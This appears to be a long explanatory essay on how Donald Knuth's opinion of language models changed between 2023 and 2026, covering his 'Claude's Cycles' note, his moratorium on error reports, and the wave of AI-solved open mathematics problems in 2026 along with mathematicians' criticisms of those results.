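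Knuth wrote that "studying the task of how to fake it" leads to plenty of insightful subproblems, but he called the consequences terrifying, citing a column by the AI critic Gary Marcus. Veit Schiele of cusy quotes the phrase about faking it and presents Knuth's conclusion as a dismissal, though Knuth's full sentence was partly complimentary.

Knuth had a better encounter with a language model in early May 2023. He had asked Wolfram how to use the ^^ operator to define a function that reads a string of hexadecimal digits, such as "2b", as a number. Hexadecimal is base 16, so 2b means 2 × 16 + 11, or 43. Knuth added that maybe he should have asked ChatGPT.

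Wolfram suggested a built-in function that does the conversion without that operator. Later that day, Wolfram gave the question to GPT-4, which wrote a one-line definition using the operator. Knuth called the response amazing and the best possible answer, assuming Wolfram wasn't tricking him. GPT-4 had used the Wolfram Language, as Knuth intended, although he hadn't named it.

In 2023, Knuth thought that language models wrote well and could sometimes answer a technical question perfectly, but he didn't trust their output and didn't want to spend time on them.

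### How far the 2026 note is a reversal

*Claude's Cycles* is much more enthusiastic. Knuth called it a joy to celebrate the advance and ended his account with "Hats off to Claude!" He imagined that the spirit of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, would be proud to have his name associated with it. Schiele took the note as a change in Knuth's view and as a sign of a new era in which insight no longer belongs only to humans.

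Knuth was less definite. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions "one of these days", but he didn't say which opinions or what would replace them.

Knuth's estimate of what models can do had risen by 2026. In 2023 he criticized ChatGPT for using technical terms without understanding them, but in 2026 he credited Claude with working out where to look for a solution to a problem he hadn't been able to solve.

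Knuth did not withdraw his complaint about invented facts. The torus problem was a poor test of that complaint because he proved Claude's rule himself and never had to trust that it was correct. An answer about a wartime letter or the chapters of a novel is useful only if the reader can trust it or check it elsewhere.

The models also still ignored instructions. ChatGPT followed Knuth's ban on the word "the" for only one paragraph, and Claude needed repeated reminders to keep its records.

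Knuth also kept to his decision about his own time. The 16 March revision of the note ends with a passage headed "Over And Out", where he asks readers not to send him further thoughts about the problem and encourages them to work with each other instead, "without putting me into the loop". He says he has to return to his draft on Hamiltonian cycles, which will contain stories he is much better qualified to write than "stories about LLMs".

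This closely resembles his request to Wolfram in 2023, but now he had more letters to deal with. By this revision, Stappers, Ho, Buzzard, Reitbauer and Aquino-Michaels had sent him news about the problem, which he had added to the note. He welcomed the results, but each one took time away from his book.

### Further surprises in 2026

On his *Recent News* page, Knuth lists *Claude's Cycles* under a heading about the first time AI greatly surprised him. In 2023 he had used words like "astonishingly" and "amazing" about the answers, but good prose and a correct line of code had evidently surprised him less.

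Knuth still puts "AI" in quotation marks. In an entry about his birthday in January 2026, he says that his Japanese friends expect this birthday to be the best, that his Brazilian friends recommend tapioca pancakes, and that he will cover up the four extra keys on his Bösendorfer piano. He adds that "AI" can explain this. The clues all refer to his turning 88, since *beiju* means an 88th birthday in Japanese and a tapioca pancake in Brazil, and a standard piano has 88 keys.

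In May he announced "three more 'AI' surprises". These were improvements to *Signed Skeletons*, a note he had posted in 2020 in memory of the mathematician John H. Conway. GPT-5.4 discovered them with coaching from Stappers and Tomas Rokicki. Rokicki also made major improvements to Knuth's interactive polyhedron viewer and told him that GPT-5.4 had helped a lot.

Unlike the torus problem, which Knuth had left open, *Signed Skeletons* was work he had already released. A model had now found something he had missed in his own results, and he reported it with evident pleasure.

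Claude also helped Soojin Nam, a friend of Knuth's in Korea, find a serious bug in one of Knuth's older programs, and Nam told him how to fix it. The program, SPIDERS, accompanies a paper that Knuth wrote with Frank Ruskey in 2001. It demonstrates coroutines, which are procedures that pause and let one another continue, and Knuth had intended it as an especially instructive example. The bug had been there for more than twenty years. Knuth's entry about it has no date, so the discovery may have come before *Claude's Cycles*.

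Another entry, from March 2026, is about a problem that Knuth tried to solve with Stanford students in 1985. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had designed self-stabilizing systems, in which a group of processors returns to correct operation from any starting state. Knuth's class looked for a way to do this with fewer states. It was the toughest of the fifty or so problems that he and his students tackled in those seminars.

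Aquino-Michaels, who had also worked on the torus problem, found exact solutions for up to six processors and better bounds for up to ten. Knuth credits language models working as research agents, but also Lean's mathematical library, far more computing power than anyone had in 1985, and modern SMT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. He describes the results as progress on a classic problem and doesn't count them among his AI surprises.

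In each case, another person ran the model and told Knuth about the result. A student put the twenty questions to ChatGPT, Wolfram consulted GPT-4, and Stappers ran Claude. They sent him only the results they thought worth his attention. By the autumn of 2026 he was hearing from far more people.

### The moratorium on error reports

For more than fifty years, Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books. As Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) explains, the first person to find an error in certain books traditionally receives a credit of $2.56 at the fictional Bank of San Serriffe. He calls this sum a hexadecimal dollar, since 256 is 100 in base 16.

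For a long time he wanted more reports. His news page still includes a request for readers to check some of his most technical exercises. Nobody had found any errors in them, but Knuth doubted he had got everything right the first time. He feared that nobody had been motivated enough to check the details.

Knuth (2026) announced in *Moratorium* that he would not look at any error reports submitted after 25 November 2026 until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book involved. Language models had made his readers so productive that reports were arriving much faster than he could read them. He wanted to take personal responsibility for the books and insisted on verifying everything himself, but the time available was "now less than zero".

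His second reason was that, judging from a random sample, other readers had already submitted the vast majority of the errors reported in recent weeks.

The policy depends on updated lists of known errors because they let readers check whether a finding is new before writing to Knuth, so he no longer has to read the same correction many times. He plans to reopen the books as their lists become ready, but his list of books open to new reports was still empty at the end of November.

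The repeats make sense if many readers give the same pages to similar models. Newsroom America points out that hundreds of people can find the same mistake independently. Each of them saves time by using a model, but the person who checks the reports gets all the extra work.

Knuth nearly predicted this in 2023. He told Wolfram that novelists had written for decades about superintelligent machines but had overlooked an earlier stage, when machines would be perhaps "0.01% intelligent" and millions of people could use them at almost no cost. The models of 2026 were far more capable than that, but Knuth was overwhelmed by how many people could use them cheaply.

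### Was worthless AI output to blame?

Some commentators gave a different explanation. Matias (2026), for example, wrote on the social network Mastodon on 29 November that Knuth had ended his programme because of "LLM slop", a term for worthless machine-generated material. However, Knuth called the policy temporary. He complained about the number of reports and the repeats, but he did not call the reports worthless.

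We can't tell from his sample how many of the reports were correct. Most were not new, but many readers could have sent him the same false alarm. Slop may therefore have been part of the problem, but Knuth gave no sign that it was the main cause, and he said that language models had made his readers more productive. Newsroom America also concluded that the problem was repetition more than fabrication.

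Matias also worried that practices like Knuth's might disappear. That concern applies whatever the quality of the reports, because a reader who finds a genuine new error can't get Knuth to look at it while the moratorium lasts.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides better evidence of declining quality. On 31 January 2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's rewards for reporting security flaws. According to figures Newsroom America cites, curl used to confirm more than 15% of submissions as real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% from 2025. These figures cover all submissions, whether or not the senders used AI, so they don't give an error rate for AI reports.

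The two responses suit different problems. Stenberg removed the reward, which had given people a reason to submit weak reports, but still accepted unpaid reports. Knuth stopped looking at new reports until he could publish the lists that would prevent repeats, and his notice doesn't mention changing the reward. In July, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, limited how many reports new researchers could submit before establishing a record of good ones.

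### The lecture of 3 December 2026

Eight days after the cut-off, Knuth gave his 30th annual Christmas lecture, "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming", at Stanford. According to Stanford University's *Donald Knuth’s Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), recent AI tools had been "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago" but were now becoming "amazingly helpful", and Knuth would explain the current situation from his experience of writing new material and revising the existing volumes.

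The announcement refers to Knuth in the third person, so the wording may not be his. If it does represent his view, it goes further than *Claude's Cycles*, where he praised a result on a single problem. The announcement describes the tools as helpful for the everyday work on his book, which he wanted to keep separate from them in 2023.

Faisal (2026) reported on 5 December, in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*, that Stanford had made the recording private after the livestream and planned to release it later in the year. Until it is released, the public has only second-hand accounts of what Knuth said. Faisal gives the most detail, but he doesn't say whether he watched the lecture.

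At least one of Faisal's dates looks wrong. He says Knuth sent Wolfram a rebuke in 2022 about a GPT-generated program for MMIX, the imaginary computer in Knuth's books. Knuth's published letter about ChatGPT is from April 2023. It mentions computer code that Wolfram had shown Knuth the day before, which may be the program Faisal means.

Faisal also reports that Knuth, like most people, felt the world shifting in December 2025, two months before the result that Knuth lists as his first great surprise from AI. Both statements can be true, since he could have noticed a general change before a model solved a problem of his own.

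According to Faisal, Knuth said the flood of error reports began in about May. He received emails listing 17 errors, then 91, then more than 200. On some days, as many as 300 reports arrived. It isn't clear whether these were emails or individual errors. If they were errors, a single long email could account for most of a day's total. At five minutes each, 300 reports would take 25 hours to check. Knuth tried to keep up throughout November but couldn't.

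Faisal's account is further evidence that many of the reports were correct. Knuth reportedly wished only that humans had found the mistakes earlier. He also described an agent that found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested how to fix it.

Besides corrections, readers were sending Knuth answers to research questions he had posed in his books, and he had started to collect them on his website under the heading "BREAKING NEWS". In March he had asked people to leave him out of any further work on the torus problem, but by December he was publishing AI-generated solutions to other problems he had posed.

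All this takes time from writing the book. hiblick (2026), who watched the lecture, notes in *Donald Knuth, Near The End* that Knuth has been working on *The Art of Computer Programming* since 1962 and has not yet started volumes five, six and seven. Faisal reports that Knuth suspended the rewards so that he could do something other than correct his past work.

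## Where the result stands among AI solutions of open problems in 2026

### Erdős problems before March

Language models had already answered a few open mathematical questions before Stappers gave Knuth's problem to Claude. Most came from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's problems on a website that marks each one as open or solved, so people had a list of open problems to try on a model.

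Several of the answers turned out not to be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had only found solutions in papers he hadn't known about. His site called a problem open if he was unaware of a solution, whether or not anyone had tried hard to solve it. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro wrote its own proof for problem 281, but a visitor to the site noticed that the answer followed from two older theorems.

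Some AI answers did hold up as new, but they concerned minor problems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Bloom calls these problems much easier than Erdős's famous ones and says they led some people to assume that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. By the end of 2025, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. Early in 2026, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt similarly pointed out that nearly every leading model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

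Knuth's problem was as obscure as many of the Erdős problems that models had solved by then. But an expert had just spent several weeks on it without finding a rule, so lack of attention can't fully explain why it was still open. Nobody has found Claude's rule in an earlier publication.

### Five later results

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid and picked a distance that occurs often. In a grid with spacing 1, for example, each point far enough from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured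 that no arrangement could do much better.

The model proved that some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above 0 and infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of increasingly large number systems from algebraic number theory.

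Noga Alon, also at Princeton, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. On 16 April, Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that some of them were truly hard. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but not within a month.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture from the 1970s. Like Knuth's problem, it is about covering a graph's edges with cycles, but each edge must lie on exactly two cycles, and the cycles can have any length. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces work because each edge borders two faces. According to the conjecture, every finite graph has such a collection unless it contains an edge whose removal would cut one part of the graph off from another. This is a much broader class than the single family of very regular digraphs in Knuth's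 problem.

By the same month, someone using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how the map changes areas or volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map's determinant is a constant other than 0, another polynomial map undoes it. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

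On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture implies several other central conjectures of analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture about how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. A Lean version of the proof existed the next day, and OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

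The November result concerns the multiplication of two n × n matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ operations, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof that the best possible method takes about n^2.25 operations, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

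| Result | How well known the problem was | What people did | Did the model supply a proof? | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for odd m, February | Posed in the answer to an exercise in Knuth's draft | Stappers posed the problem, restarted Claude and reminded it to keep records | No, Knuth proved the rule | Tests up to m = 101, a written proof, Lean |
| Unit distance, May | One of the best-known problems in discrete geometry | OpenAI gave its model the problem | Yes, in one attempt, though people later improved the text | Nine outside mathematicians, Lean |
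| Cycle double cover, July | Famous in graph theory | OpenAI wrote a detailed prompt | Yes | Lean |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Notorious throughout algebra | A user worked with Fable | The example is itself the disproof | Direct calculation |
| Local smoothing, October | Central to analysis since 1991 | OpenAI ran its own models | Yes | Lean |
| Matrix multiplication, November | Central to the theory of algorithms | OpenAI ran its own models | Yes | Others re-proved the faster method, and Lean checked the exponent |

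Some of the Lean checks depend on older theorems that Lean hasn't verified. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that turned the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. This version assumes two earlier results, which people compared with the original sources. Another team's version is more than twice as long and assumes the same two results. The system's version of the cycle double cover proof has 5,713 lines and also assumes some earlier work. Knuth's proof doesn't need such results because it uses only arithmetic modulo m.

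### The 100 most-discussed problems

In September, Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were autonomously resolving major open questions, although three years earlier they couldn't reliably add two numbers. On 6 October OpenAI released results on hundreds of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The problems it described as fully solved are about 6% of the 4,000.

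In early December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most in any single year of that period was four. All 32 were resolved after Claude's rule. The most famous problem resolved was the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with internal Claude models.

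Knuth's problem would not qualify for such a list, because it had no name and, before 2026, no literature of its own. This isn't a criticism of the question, since most Erdős problems wouldn't qualify either. But Claude's result can't count as an early example of what djbinder measured, which was the solution of problems that whole fields had worked on.

### What was distinctive about the March result

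Knuth's note stands out partly because anyone could use the model it describes. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* points out that the public had no access to the model behind the unit distance result. The public also had no access to the early version of OpenAI's Astra model that produced ten results the company announced in August. Stappers used a model that had been on sale for three weeks, and lhl could try the problem again with the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof is the closest later case, since OpenAI published it on the day of the model's full public release.

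Claude also worked with modest resources. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that for the cycle double cover proof, GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to use up to 64 agents in parallel, to spend at least eight hours before giving up, and not to dismiss the problem just because it was unsolved. Stappers worked with Claude for one session of about an hour, and most of his prompting was about keeping records.

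However, the low cost soon stopped being unusual. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the text the model generated to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of OpenAI's public model. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the average result in the October release cost $100 to $1,000.

By then, what Stappers had done was routine. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026), a mathematician at Ohio State University, calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field" and gives a mocking recipe for solving one with AI. The recipe is to find a problem that isn't too famous but that a respected mathematician cared enough to write down, paste it into a public model with some encouragement, and wait an hour or two. Knuth's problem fits this description almost perfectly.

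Knuth's account also includes more failures than most announcements of AI results, such as Claude's early dead ends and its failure on the even case. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning. It also measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation, which nobody has done for Knuth's problem. But in the October release, only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. So Knuth's note, though selective, is a useful record of how a model reached an answer.

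Knuth was an unusually good witness. He had tried to solve the problem himself, could check the answer himself, didn't work for an AI company, and had been wary of language models for years. Nine experts reported on the unit distance result in far more mathematical detail, but Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that OpenAI had asked for their report. Knuth's reputation probably explains much of the attention his problem received, but it doesn't make the problem more important.

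### Abilities that the session did not show

The later proofs required work that Claude did not have to do for odd m. Claude could write a candidate rule and check within seconds whether it worked for a small grid. A similar test would have been useless for the unit distance problem, so the model working on it had to rely on a general argument. An ordinary square grid of n points already has nearly 2n pairs at distance 1. Even with Sawin's improvement, the new proof guarantees more than 2n pairs only when n^0.014 is greater than 2, which requires about 3 × 10²¹ points.

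Proving that something is impossible can be harder still. OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof shows that no method can beat the exponent 9/4, so it has to cover methods nobody has thought of. In exploration 29, Claude ruled out many ways to repair its near miss, but these were variations on a single design.

The session also gave little indication that models would soon connect distant fields. Claude's problem was about a Cayley digraph, and it used standard ideas from that subject, whereas the unit distance proof applied theorems about number systems to points in a plane. Sawin explains that experts might have missed this connection because replacing the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system gives a result no better than Erdős's, so there seems to be no reason to try a whole sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman, one of Sawin's co-authors, had briefly looked for a counterexample.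 He had thought of using larger and larger number systems, but found the idea "very scary" because so many choices have to work together.

The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers, writing with Alon and colleagues, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert can replace a short hint with a search through all the possibilities, so the measure also counts search time. Claude's rule is easy by this standard. The hints would be to group the vertices into layers and to let the choice in each layer depend on one coordinate. That leaves the 74,088 rules counted earlier, which a computer can test in seconds.

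Gowers thought the unit distance disproof also needed fairly few hints. He had misheard the news at first and spent an evening believing that the model had proved Erdős right. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer getting lucky after many attempts. In May, it was therefore reasonable to suspect that AI was mainly good at finding unexpected examples, a pattern Claude's rule would have fitted.

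Later results don't support this suspicion. Only 78 (21%) of the 372 results that Leech and colleagues counted are counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Gowers himself had bet in May that progress would continue and that models would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

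Nobody could have inferred this from Claude's hour of work in February. GPT-5.4 Pro's long proof for even m, which came a week after Knuth's first note, was a better sign of what was coming, although it started from a known rule.

### Complaints about AI proofs, and the replies

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, noted that closely related ideas were already in the literature and that the model's paper did not credit them properly. Readers would assume that a human author who left out such references had reached the ideas independently, but they can't assume this of a model, which has in some sense seen all the earlier work. The nine supplied much of the missing history, including work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, asked whether mathematicians who post their papers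 freely have really agreed to let AI companies build profitable results on them.

Wood also objected to judging AI by its successes. The published proof doesn't show how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects it will often be easier for a model to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. In her view, the same group of experts could have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to, though nobody had a reason to ask without the model's proof.

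These concerns became a practical problem when OpenAI released 722 papers in October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 9 October that OpenAI had already withdrawn three of them because of a misplaced minus sign. One topologist complained that mathematicians now had to check everything or concede that all the conjectures were proved. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his field too vague to count as proofs, so he couldn't point to a specific error in them. Chaim Goodman-Strauss found new ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile, but thought it needlessly hard to read and far from publishable.

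Lean proofs still needed expert readers. Johan Commelin, who directs the organization that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, said that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs appeared to prove less than the papers claimed, although he hadn't confirmed this himself.

Defenders of the release replied that such errors are normal. Leech and colleagues counted 14 papers that needed repairs besides the three withdrawn, and pointed out that new mathematics by humans often needs repairs too. Their reply is fair about the error rate, though they wrote it only four days after the release. It doesn't answer Dafermos, because nobody can find the errors in an argument too vague to follow.

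Other mathematicians defended the results themselves. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, said the release clearly included major advances. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described finding one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

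The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians, called for a boycott of OpenAI. Its statement described the release as "a demonstration of power" and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compared this objection to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his identities. But he agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, and he wanted to keep human understanding central to mathematics. He argued that people who understood the new ideas in the papers could use them for many other things.

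Within weeks of the announcement of Knuth's note, people had proved the rule, checked it in Lean, counted similar rules and found a simpler one. They could do this because there was only one short rule and many people wanted to study it. Hundreds of long papers are harder to study this way, because each may have only a handful of experts, and they have other work to do. Litt suggested treating the October papers as "raw data" for now. Bloom announced changes to his website meant to draw attention to why a statement is true, so that people stop using the list of Erdős problems as a scoreboard.
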